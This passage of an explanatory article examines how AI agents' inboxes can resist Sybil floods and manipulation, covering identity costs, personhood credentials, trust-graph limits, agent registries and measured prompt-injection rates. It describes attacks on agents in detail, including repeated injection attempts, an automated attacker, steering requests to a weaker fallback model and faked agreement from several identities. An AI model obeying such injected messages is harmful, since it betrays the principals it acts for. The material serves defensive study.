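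Maleki and colleagues applied their model to phone-verified Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A verification code cost 14 cents, and a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents. They assumed that a SIM card could verify five accounts, because 58% of abusive accounts shared a number with at least four others. Pricing each account separately overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 4.3 with the cheapest SIM cards and 1.6 with the most expensive. Sellers offered verified accounts for as little as 8.5 cents, less than the 14.6 cents it would have cost to make an account with its own number, so they were probably sharing numbers or had found a cheaper way to verify. Updating only the code prices, to those from 2024 and 2025, gives a factor between 1.2 and 4.3.

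The remedy is to limit how many accounts can share a phone number. A 42-cent SIM card costs as much as three verification codes, so sharing would save nothing if each number could verify at most three accounts. An attacker who needed 60 accounts would then pay $8.74 instead of $5.38. The limit doesn't affect a person with one account, but it burdens families that share a phone, and the service has to record which accounts belong to which number. If SIM cards cost 14 cents, only a limit of one account per number would work.

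The Tor network made the opposite change in 2023, when it raised the number of relays allowed per internet address from two to eight. Tor hides who is visiting a website by passing traffic through these relays, which volunteers run. To run a quarter of the relays that act as directories for hidden websites, an attacker would have needed 938 relays, which required 469 addresses before the change and 118 after it. Maleki and colleagues calculated that this lowered the cost of the attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a relay. They don't claim that anyone took advantage of the change. The number of honest relays also grew that year, which raised the cost of the attack again.

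Domain names are an extreme case for an agent's inbox. The owner of a domain can create any number of addresses under it, so *m* has no limit and the cost per address falls to almost nothing. A recipient could set a limit per domain, but millions of unrelated people share the domains of the large mail providers. For those domains, the recipient would have to set the limit per address and rely on the providers to limit how many accounts each person opens.

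### Raising the price during an attack

An attacker can't reuse a resource across identities if each identity uses it up. Gupta, Saia and Young's survey defines resource burning as the verifiable consumption of a resource, which may be computation, storage, bandwidth or human effort. Proof of work is the best-known example. A refunded deposit doesn't count, because its owner can use the same money for the next identity.

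*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains why many researchers thought that proof of work could not stop Sybil attacks. An attacker could profit by outspending the honest participants unless those participants spent more than the target was worth. They would have to spend that much every time they defended the target, so the total cost of defence would soon exceed its value.

One answer is to charge high prices only while many newcomers are arriving. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, describe a system called Ergo, which keeps false identities in the minority in a network whose members make decisions together. It works like this:

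1. A server estimates how often honest members join, using only changes in the total membership.
2. Each newcomer solves a challenge whose difficulty is 1 plus the number of identities that joined recently. "Recently" means within the average time between two honest arrivals.
3. When the number of members joining and leaving exceeds an eleventh of the membership, the server gives everyone a challenge of difficulty 1 at the same moment and removes those who fail.

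The last step tests everyone at the same time, as Douceur's result requires. The rising difficulty means that a large attack takes a lot of work. If an attacker adds 100 identities for each honest newcomer, those identities require 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of work, or 5,050 in total. An honest newcomer who arrives after them must do 101 units. Doubling the number of false identities roughly doubles the newcomer's work but quadruples the attacker's.

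Let *T* be what the attacker spends per second and *J* the number of honest members who join per second. Gupta and colleagues proved that fewer than a sixth of identities are ever false, and that honest members together spend at most on the order of

*α*^6·*β*^4·(√(*T*·(*J* + 1)) + *J*)

per second. During a heavy attack, an attacker who spends 100 times as much makes honest members spend only about ten times as much. The factor *α* is the most that the honest joining rate can change from one period to the next, and *β* measures how unevenly honest members come and go within a period. If the joining rate can double, *α*^6 is 64, so the formula is a better guide to how costs grow than to their actual size. In simulations based on four real networks, honest members spent up to about 100 times less with Ergo than with earlier defences.

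An earlier version of Ergo had the same square-root growth. Gupta, Saia and Young (2019), in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses*, proved that no algorithm in a large family could do fundamentally better. But the earlier version had to know the rate at which honest members joined, and it worked only if they joined at least a fixed time apart, as *ToGCom* (2020) explains. Ergo removed both requirements.

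Ergo still needs closely synchronised clocks and either a trusted server or a committee with an honest majority. The theorem also requires that the attacker can solve at most one in 18 challenges when everyone is solving them at once. A forum with 1,000 honest members, each using one processor core, would meet this condition only if the attacker had at most 58 cores, which would rent for $2.32 an hour at 4 cents per core. The proof could tolerate a somewhat larger share, but computation is a weak basis for limiting identities in a small community.

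An inbox can use a simpler scheme because it doesn't need to keep attackers in the minority. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes a server that charges for each request. The price starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each request, until the server estimates that one genuine request has arrived and resets the price to 1. An attacker gains nothing by using many identities, because the price depends only on the number of requests.

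The next table applies this to an agent that receives 50 genuine messages a day and pays 0.9 cents to read each message. The starting price is also 0.9 cents. The junk arrives in equal batches, one before each genuine message, which is the cheapest arrangement for the attacker.

| | 5,000 junk messages | 50,000 junk messages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker pays | $2,273 | $225,225 |
| Each honest sender pays | 91 cents | $9.01 |
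| All honest senders pay | $45 | $450 |
| Recipient pays for reading | $45 | $450 |

If an attacker sends ten times as much junk, its own cost rises 100-fold and everyone else's rises tenfold. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, with a reasonably accurate estimate, the combined cost to the recipient and honest senders grows roughly as √(*B*·(*g* + 1)), where *B* is the attacker's spending and *g* is the number of genuine requests, and that no other pricing algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With filtering alone, the cost grows in proportion to the attack, even if the filter removes 99.9% of junk.

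The server needs to know roughly how many genuine requests arrive, but not which ones are genuine. A shop that normally gets 50 enquiries a day could use that figure. A bad estimate raises everyone's costs. Delays can too, because the price may go up while a message is on its way. In Chakraborty and colleagues' scheme for slow connections, the server raises the price only in powers of two, and senders double their offer after each refusal.

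The theorem accounts for what honest senders pay, but it assumes that they will pay. Many strangers with a simple question would give up rather than pay 91 cents, let alone $9. A rival would have to spend $2,273 a day to drive away 50 enquiries worth $250 in total. This would rarely make commercial sense, but it could still appeal to someone with a grudge.

### Credentials for people

An authority of the kind Douceur described doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each person one identity, using in-person ceremonies, body scans or vouching by acquaintances. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes digital credentials that governments or other trusted institutions could issue. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and nobody can link a holder's activity across services, even if the issuers and services pool their records.

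To enrol, a person shows the issuer evidence that depends on the physical world, such as a passport, and the issuer checks that it hasn't already given that person a credential. When the person later signs up for a service, their device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The service also receives a pseudonym that is always the same for that person at that service and different everywhere else. The service can then limit each pseudonym to one account or ban it permanently. The scheme works against AI because software can't pass as a human in person or break modern cryptography.

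Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that no single institution controls who can take part. With five issuers, a person could hold up to five identities at a service that accepts all five, which is still far fewer than 5,000.

Having several issuers also helps people who can't meet one issuer's requirements. According to the 2024 paper, about 850 million people had no official identification, and an issuer that relied on acquaintances instead of passports could reach some of them. An inbox could also accept a deposit instead of a credential, but people without documents often can't afford one.

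Issuers would have a lot of power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could issue itself credentials in the names of people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and collecting as little personal data as possible. Having several issuers makes it harder to silence someone, but it doesn't prevent fraud, because one corrupt issuer can supply false identities to every inbox that accepts its credentials.

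The privacy protection also makes floods harder to stop. Pseudonyms differ between services, so two recipients on different services can't tell that the same person wrote to both. A spammer with one genuine credential could send a message to each of a million inboxes, and no recipient would see more than one. Limiting the total would require a shared count. An issuer could give each holder, say, 20 anonymous single-use tokens a day, but recipients would have to check each token against a shared list of used ones.

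### Rented credentials and repeated checks

Attackers can also steal credentials, or rent them from people who need the money. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. Suppose a credential rents for $5 a month and an inbox accepts one message a day from each person. Sending that inbox 5,000 messages a day takes 5,000 credentials, which cost $25,000 a month, or about 17 cents per message. But the attacker can amortize the same credentials across many inboxes, and at 1,000 inboxes the cost falls below 0.02 cents per message.

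Regular renewal makes a stolen or rented credential less useful. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes that every identity repeatedly prove a person is behind it. In each time window, the system sends each identity a new challenge, such as reading a random phrase aloud or tracking a moving target, and allows only seconds for the answer. Each answer is valid for one identity in one window. If a person can solve at most τ challenges per window, an attacker with *m* people can keep at most *m*·τ identities active. The human effort an attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of identities, and the attacker must supply it again in every window.

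Keeping many identities active may still cost an attacker little. If each identity must pass one eight-second challenge a day, one worker could maintain 3,600 identities in an eight-hour shift. In the phone-verification data from 2013 and 2014, human solvers charged about 70 cents per thousand captchas. At that rate, 10,000 identities would cost $7 a day. The system could limit each person to answering for one identity by challenging everyone at the same moment, but honest people would then all have to be awake and at their screens.

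The proof also assumes that automated answers almost never succeed, which the paper's own test doesn't support for every type of challenge. Thirty people solved between 85% and 100% of the challenges, depending on the type. AI models solved 12% of the image-matching challenges, 18% of the reasoning challenges and almost none of the other two types. With an 18% success rate, an attacker could keep 1,800 out of 10,000 identities active in a window without hiring anyone. The models date from before January 2026, so the gap between people and models has probably narrowed.

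Maleki and colleagues accept that the system would need new types of challenge as AI improves, and alternatives for people who can't see, hear or move well enough to do some of them. They also warn that frequent challenges would tire users. This is a particular drawback for people who use agents, since a main reason to have an agent is to be interrupted less.

### Binding agents to their principals

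Personhood credentials don't transfer directly to agents, because an agent is a program that its operator can copy in seconds, along with any keys and credentials it holds. A rule of one credential per agent does little to limit an attacker who can turn one agent into a thousand, so the limit has to apply to the principal, the person or organization the agents act for.

Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove that a real person is behind it without revealing who, and that a service could recognise several agents as belonging to the same person. In an inbox, a limit per principal could work like this:

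1. An issuer verifies a person or firm and gives it a credential.
2. The principal signs a permission for each of its agents, with an expiry date.
3. An agent that writes to a stranger attaches its permission and a proof that the principal's credential is valid.
4. The recipient's software derives the principal's pseudonym, which is the same for all of the principal's agents, and counts messages under that pseudonym.

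If the recipient allows each principal one first message a week, 5,000 copies of one principal's agent can send only one a week between them. The recipient can also block all 5,000 at once if one misbehaves. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy principals to verify their agents voluntarily, because recipients would become suspicious of unverified agents. Such suspicion makes sense once most honest senders have credentials. Until then, a missing credential is only weak evidence about a sender, and the recipient would do better to prioritize verified messages than to reject the rest.

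A pseudonym is enough to count an agent's messages but not to identify someone to sue. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that every agent should be traceable to a legally responsible person or organisation, since AI has no legal standing. An ordinary cryptographic key can't establish this because it shows only that someone has the key, not who is operating the agent or which program is running. In their system, the agent checks its owner's biometrics, and a public registry on a blockchain links the agent to an owner who has passed an identity check. The agent also produces a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program.

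These checks would make it harder for a thief to use a stolen key or substitute a different program. They wouldn't stop an owner from registering a program that sends spam, so the recipient still needs a limit. They also wouldn't stop prompt injection, since an agent can run the registered code and still obey a hostile message. All of its principal's agents might then be blocked because of something a stranger made one of them do.

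Limiting identities per company is harder than limiting them per person. One person can often register several companies, so an attacker might get around a per-company limit for only a few registration fees. To prevent this, the issuer would have to find out who owns each company and apply one limit to all of an owner's companies. A large honest firm may also need a higher limit than a single person, and someone has to decide how much higher.

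The technical standards are still unfinished. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed standards for Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, and found that only two of the 13 written specifically for AI agents were final. Developers sometimes use draft standards, but a recipient can't yet expect an unknown sender's agent to carry a credential that the recipient's software can check.

Binding would also have done little to stop the iLands emails. Many separate users had set up those agents, so a limit of one message per principal could have let most of the 40 emails reach Jeff Sebo. Each could have carried a valid credential from a different person who had never written to him, so his agent would have needed to know how those senders had treated other people to decide which emails to read.

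## Using earned trust to rank strangers

If an agent knew how each stranger had treated other people, it could read mail from the well-behaved ones first. But few senders have credentials that tie them to one identity, so a sender can usually escape a bad record by taking a new name.

### Why newcomers start at the bottom

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told an online support group made-up stories about an eating disorder. When members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another. After a similar fraud, a group for parents of premature babies began checking that its members were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

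If a group treats newcomers better than known cheats, a cheat will take a new name to get the better treatment. The group can't tell renamed cheats from real newcomers, so it can only deter cheating by treating all newcomers badly.

Friedman and Resnick used a simple model to compare permanent names with names that members can change freely. In each round, members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the members. If names are permanent, almost everyone can cooperate, because members need only punish whoever cheated in the last round. If members can change names freely, one can cheat, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer.

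Members could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone ever cheats. This works on paper, but one malicious member, or one person who presses the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone. A sturdier rule is to make newcomers pay dues, which means that newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes cheat them. The average payoff per round then falls from 1 to about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*).

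Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large group where a few people cheat or make mistakes. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the loss is about 5%, and newcomers bear it first. Established members have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of encounters, and a newcomer can expect to lose slightly in the first round instead of gaining a point.

The proof also shows that dues waste least when established members receive them. Fees can be paid to those members, unlike proof of work, but they burden the poor most. In one of the paper's examples, rich members care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A fee would have to be about 100 to outweigh the extra point a rich member gains by cheating, but a poor member earns only about 10 in an average stay, so would never join.

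If an issuer gave each person only one permanent pseudonym, this would restore full cooperation without requiring dues from newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proposed this in 2001, and it resembles the personhood credentials that researchers now recommend. Until most senders have such a credential, a recipient needs another reason to trust a newcomer, such as a link to someone it already trusts.

### Counting links across the boundary

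A trust graph maps who trusts whom. An attacker can create any number of fake identities and have them vouch for one another, so simple vouching fails in Douceur's analysis. But the attacker can't create trust on behalf of honest participants. Defences based on trust graphs therefore limit the fakes' gains according to the links from honest participants to fake ones.

Suppose a shop's agent reads mail from strangers only if a chain of trust connects them to the shop. Every link in the chain has a weekly message limit, and each message counts toward the limit of every link it passes through.

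| Who trusts whom | Messages a week |
|---|---|
| The shop trusts Ana | 6 |
| The shop trusts Ben | 4 |
| Ana trusts Cleo | 3 |
| Ana trusts one of the attacker's identities | 2 |
| Ben trusts Dan | 3 |
| Ben trusts one of the attacker's identities | 1 |
| Each fake trusts every other fake | 1,000 |

The attacker has 1,000 fakes, but all their messages have to pass through Ana's link or Ben's link to the attacker. Together they can send the shop three messages a week, and adding another 100,000 fakes would not change that. In general,

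junk messages ≤ the sum of *c*(*u*, *v*) over all links from an honest *u* to a fake *v*,

where *c*(*u*, *v*) is the link's limit.

If the attacker persuades Cleo to trust a fake with five messages a week, the total rises only to six, because Ana passes on no more than three messages through Cleo. Those three would use up Cleo's allowance, so her own messages would not reach the shop until the following week. This gives people some reason to be careful about whom they trust. But an honest stranger whom nobody in the graph trusts can't send anything.

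### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

Ostra, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses limits of this kind against unwanted messages. SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues introduced in *SybilGuard* (2006), instead limits how many fake identities an honest member will accept. It works without a central authority:

1. Each member permanently pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one, so a route that arrives by a given link always leaves by its partner.
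2. Each member sends a long route through the network and registers a cryptographic key with the members along it. Each route has room for one key.
3. A member accepts a newcomer if their two routes cross and the member at the crossing has the newcomer's key on record.

Two long routes among honest members will probably cross. A fake's route can reach them only through a link between an attacker and an honest member. All routes that enter through the same link follow the same path from then on, differing only in how many steps they have left. If each route is *l* steps long, fewer than *l* fakes can register through that link, however many the attacker creates.

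In a simulated network of a million honest members, this allowed about 2,000 fakes per link. An attacker with 500 links could therefore match the honest population, and above roughly 15,000 links the guarantee no longer held. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the long route with many short ones, which rarely cross the boundary. This cut the fakes per link to about ten and raised the number of links an attacker needed to nearly 100,000. They also proved that methods of this type can't do much better.

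Both systems assume that the honest part of the network has no bottleneck of its own. Yu and colleagues tested this on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that random walks spread through each network within 10 to 20 steps. But a close-knit group of honest newcomers with a single outside link looks just like a group of fakes. *Distributed Computing Column 43* surveys other systems that rely on social networks, including SybilInfer, Gatekeeper and SumUp.

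### How readily people trust fakes

The guarantee is weak if honest people readily link to fakes. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) measured how often this happened on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. It compared 1,000 fake accounts with 1,000 ordinary ones and found that users accepted 26% of friend requests from the fakes and 79% from the ordinary accounts. Most of the fakes had photos of attractive young people and approached popular users, who are less careful about whom they accept. At a 26% acceptance rate, 1,000 fakes could collect 100,000 links by sending 385 requests each.

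More than 70% of about 660,000 fake accounts had no links to other fakes. The largest connected group contained 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to ordinary users. Even at ten fakes per link to an ordinary user, SybilLimit's bound would have allowed this group 98 million accounts. Every connected group of fakes had more links to ordinary users than among its own members, so none had the sparse connections to ordinary users that these defences depend on.

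Renren had more success with a detector that monitored behaviour. It combined how often an account sent friend requests, what share of them people accepted, and how many of the account's friends knew each other. Simple thresholds caught 98.7% of the fakes in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary accounts, which would be 600,000 people across all of Renren. The version Renren used adjusted its thresholds as it ran and led to about 100,000 bans in six months.

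A single recipient sees too few of a sender's messages to use such a detector. The detector would also treat an honest new supplier as suspicious, since new suppliers write to many people who don't know each other and most of those people decline.

### Would AI agents be more careful?

No comparable acceptance rate seems to exist for AI agents. The closest evidence comes from the Pilot Protocol, a network where two agents can communicate only after both agree to trust each other. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026), by the network's creator, mapped the links among 626 agents and found that each had about five, or less than 1% of those possible. The agents may have been selective, but the data don't include refusals, so perhaps they just made few requests.

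Some of the trust links don't look like careful choices. Calin found that 64% of agents had set up a link with themselves, possibly because they were following an automated script. Many other links joined agents that had registered at about the same time. If registering together is enough to earn trust, an attacker can add a few fake agents every hour, and each batch can form links with the real agents that register alongside it. About a third of the agents had no chain of links to the main group, so a defence based on links would have shut them out even if they were all honest.

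The agents in *OpenLife* (2026), a project on long-running autonomous agents, set a stricter test for themselves. An agent had to show a continuous record of running on its own budget and get signatures from established agents that recognised it. These signatures are harder to fake than a new account, but they show only that an agent has been around for a while, so a dishonest agent that waited long enough could get them too.

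Agents' mistakes may also be more uniform than people's. If thousands of agents use the same model, a request that fools one will probably fool many others. An attacker can also exploit the trust that other agents already place in one agent, as happened in Microsoft's test of a live agent network.

### Open registries and their ratings

The largest open records of agents don't use the structure of trust links. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing agents on blockchains, has separate registries for identities, client ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between the launch on 29 January 2026 and 13 May. On that date, the registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three. Zhang and colleagues report that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities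 by October.

Few of the identities in the May count belonged to working agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service, about 12,000 in all. The rest weren't necessarily fraudulent, because some platforms register identities in bulk for later use. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to other addresses.

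The ratings are a bigger problem. An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can do so from a second wallet. The registry averages ratings without enforcing a scale, and some raters entered revenue in dollars while others gave a score out of 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but one extra perfect rating would still lift the typical agent's average above 90. On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent to submit, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments.

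At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The study also traced the wallet that first funded each rater. It flagged 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base for sharing a funder with other raters. Removing the flagged raters' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings.

A shared funder doesn't prove a Sybil attack, since a company that sets up wallets for unrelated customers would leave the same trace. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels from agent to agent, which looks automated. An agent that ranks strangers by these averages would mostly be ranking them by whether they will spend a few cents on ratings.

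### AgentValve's limit on payments

AgentValve, the payment check that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the public score with a limit that depends on who is paying. Each link carries an amount of money instead of a number of messages. A payment works like this:

1. The payer's software looks for paths of trust from the payer to the seller. Each path can have at most *H* links, and the system also caps the number of paths.
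2. A program on the blockchain checks that the links have enough unused capacity. It then sends the money and reserves that amount of capacity on every link used.
3. The payer rates the result. A good rating frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from payer to seller, worth the amount paid. A neutral rating only frees the capacity, and a bad one destroys it.
4. If the payer gives no rating before a deadline, the system treats the result as neutral.

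The seller gets the money at once, so the payer can't recover it like a deposit. But the scheme limits the amount that honest payers can have at risk with dishonest sellers at any moment to the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. If the figures in the earlier table were dollars, the shop could have at most $3 at risk with the attacker's 1,000 identities combined. Reserving the capacity in the same step as the payment prevents two simultaneous payments from using the same $3.

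Attackers can also pose as customers and leave bad ratings to destroy trust between honest agents. They first need links to honest sellers, and an attacker gains a link only by paying the seller and giving a good rating. Zhang and colleagues proved that the capacity destroyed is at most *H* − 1 times what the attackers have paid honest sellers. With *H* = 6, attackers who have paid $100 can destroy up to $500 of capacity. Some of that $100 may have bought services they wanted anyway, or come back as refunds, so the attack can cost them less than $100.

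#### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues built a test network from payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum. It had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, with a median capacity of about $12. They then added up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simple policies based on public scores, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes, but under AgentValve it never exceeded the boundary limit. The test held the boundary links fixed, so it confirms that the software enforces the limit but doesn't show how hard it is for an attacker to gain more links.

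Honest payers often couldn't pay. The next table gives the share of attempted payments that went through for the Ethereum network and for a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each.

| Routes allowed | Ethereum network | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| One path of up to 2 links | 13% | 0% |
| Four paths of up to 6 links | 41% | 85% |
| Eight paths of up to 10 links | 50% | 100% |

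The Ethereum results overstate how often owners could pay each other, because the test tried only pairs that a path already connected. Those make up 1.8% of all pairs, so a randomly chosen pair could pay each other less than 1% of the time. Adding initial links from trusted members would help. The network is also fragile, since removing its most important link disconnected 12% of the connected pairs.

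In the cheapest case, a single direct link, AgentValve costs 4 to 21 cents per payment at Ethereum's prices and takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary transfer. A single path of eight links costs 11 to 56 cents, and eight separate paths of that length cost 67 cents to $3.36. The payer's later rating adds a few cents. In the Ethereum data, 87% of payments went to someone the payer had paid before, so the cheapest case would be common. Payments to strangers, which are the reason for the check, would usually need the longer paths.

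#### Getting in, and cheating later

A new seller can get its first link by paying a nonrefundable fee, much like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model. A $20 fee buys $20 of capacity from one of the system's initial trusted members. A fraudster who pays the fee, takes $20 from a customer and receives a bad rating gains nothing. But if the customer doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline, the fraudster gets the capacity back and can use it again.

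Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentValve limits how much money is at risk at any one moment, not the total that attackers steal over time. Good ratings also raise the limit. A seller could do $1,000 of honest work, earn $1,000 of direct trust, and then take $1,000 from the same customers and deliver nothing. Attackers who steal nothing can still tie up capacity by repeatedly making payments and letting the deadline pass.

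### Ranking an inbox

AgentValve protects an agent's money but not its reading budget, because a stranger can send a message without a payment. An inbox could apply the same accounting to messages, as in the shop example, to decide which to read first.

Take the agent that can read 200 messages a day and receives 50 genuine ones and 5,000 junk ones. Suppose 40 of the genuine messages come from known correspondents and ten from strangers, six of whom have a path of trust to the agent, and that 30 of the junk messages also have a path, through links to attackers. The agent first reads the 40 messages from people it knows, then the 36 from strangers with a path. It uses its remaining 124 reads on messages picked at random from the other 4,974.

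The agent reads 46 of the 50 genuine messages, compared with about two if it read in random order. Each of the four strangers without a path has only a 2.5% chance of having their message read. If the attackers won enough new links to let through 160 junk messages instead of 30, the agent would miss some of the connected strangers too and would have no reads left for the other four. The recipient can avoid shutting out strangers without a path by reserving some reads for them each day, and can let them post a deposit to improve their chances.

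## Resisting repeated persuasion and false agreement

Ranking doesn't keep out all the junk. The agent in the last example uses its 200 daily reads on 46 genuine messages and about 154 junk ones, any of which may try to manipulate it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p*), the earlier formula for *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives an almost 10% chance that at least one succeeds in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 79% in 154. So if every junk message were an attack, an agent that resists 99 attempts in 100 would probably be manipulated on its first day.

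### Why attempts are not independent

Whether an attack works depends largely on the agent's model, its instructions and the tools it can use, and these stay the same from one attempt to the next. Suppose one agent in 20 has a weakness that lets a fifth of attempts through, and the other 19 resist every attempt. A random attempt on a random agent works 1% of the time. But after 100 attempts on each agent, only 5% of agents have failed, because all the successful attempts were against the agents with the weakness.

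Attackers can also learn from refusals, so *p* may rise with each attempt and the formula's result may be too low.

Different recipients' agents also tend to fail together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 warns that if an attack works on that model, one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. A shop's agent may therefore run for months without trouble and then fail on the same afternoon as thousands of others.

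### Measured success rates

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections, then turns the most widely effective ones into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeds if it causes an irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The next table compares several published results with what the formula predicts from the success rate for one attempt.

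| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 benchmark | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | 100% |

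The July figures come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the Opus 4.5 figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat. The attacks differ from test to test, so the table can't rank the models, but it shows that the formula overstates the risk more as successes become more common. At very low rates, the formula and the measured results agree because an attack that almost never works rarely works twice in the same place.

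Other developers' models did worse on the September benchmark. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan, an outside firm, tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, whereas the other models may have had some protection. Anthropic chose which results to publish.

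An agent's vulnerability depends a great deal on how it receives text. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other software tools. Fetching mail as text through an email tool is closest to the last case, so a principal has good reason not to let an agent read mail from a screen. Tool use isn't safe for every model, though. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

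#### Attackers who practise

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, that improves its attacks by testing them. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 without special protections, 9.26% of attempts worked, and Shade broke 31 scenarios. It would have broken all 40 if every attempt had the same independent chance of working. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 0.3% of attempts worked, and Shade broke seven scenarios, compared with about 18 expected under the same assumption.

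Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% in the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Shade trained on the scenarios used to score it, while real attackers don't know their target's set-up and risk detection each time they try. That reasoning is fair for an agent with an unusual set-up, but an attacker can buy a popular shopping agent, practise on it in private, and send only the attacks that worked.

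The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's software passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content blocks it, which happened to about 64% of requests in this test. None of the attacks worked on the other 2,826 requests, which Fable 5.1 answered itself. An inbox that sends some messages to a cheaper model has the same weakness, because an attacker may be able to write messages that go to the easier target.

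OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### When several strangers agree

An attacker can also make a false claim more convincing by repeating it under several names. Suppose a witness reports a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One report favours the claim by 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. If three witnesses report it independently, the ratios multiply to 64 to 1.

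Now suppose that when the claim is false, there is a 10% chance that one attacker controls all three witnesses and has each of them report it. The probability of receiving all three reports is then 0.8³, or 0.512, if the claim is true, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or about 0.107, if it is false. The ratio falls to about 4.8 to 1.

For *n* witnesses who all report, and a probability *ε* that an attacker controls them when the claim is false, the ratio is

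0.8^*n* / (*ε* + (1 − *ε*)·0.2^*n*).

The numerator of this fraction can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below *ε*, so the ratio can't exceed 1/*ε*, which is 10 here, however many reports arrive. The ratio stays well below that limit. It is highest with three witnesses and drops to about 1.1 with ten, because ten honest witnesses would all report a true claim only 11% of the time, while an attacker's ten always do.

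The difference matters most for surprising claims. If one unexpected audit request in 100 is genuine, a ratio of 64 raises the chance that a given request is genuine to 39%, but a ratio of 4.8 raises it to less than 5%. Limits on identities help by reducing *ε*. If *ε* were 1%, three reports would favour the claim by about 29 to 1.

An agent can gain more from one witness it chose itself than from any number who volunteered. If the attacker doesn't control that witness, its report multiplies the ratio by the full 4, raising it from 4.8 to about 19. A fourth volunteer, who might be under the attacker's control, would instead lower the ratio from 4.8 to 4.0.

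### Microsoft's test of a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes researchers' attacks on an internal platform that hosted more than 100 agents. Each agent worked for a person and became active every few minutes to post on a forum, send private messages or trade. The agents used several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and had built up weeks of conversation history. They could vote on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

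#### Three fake auditors

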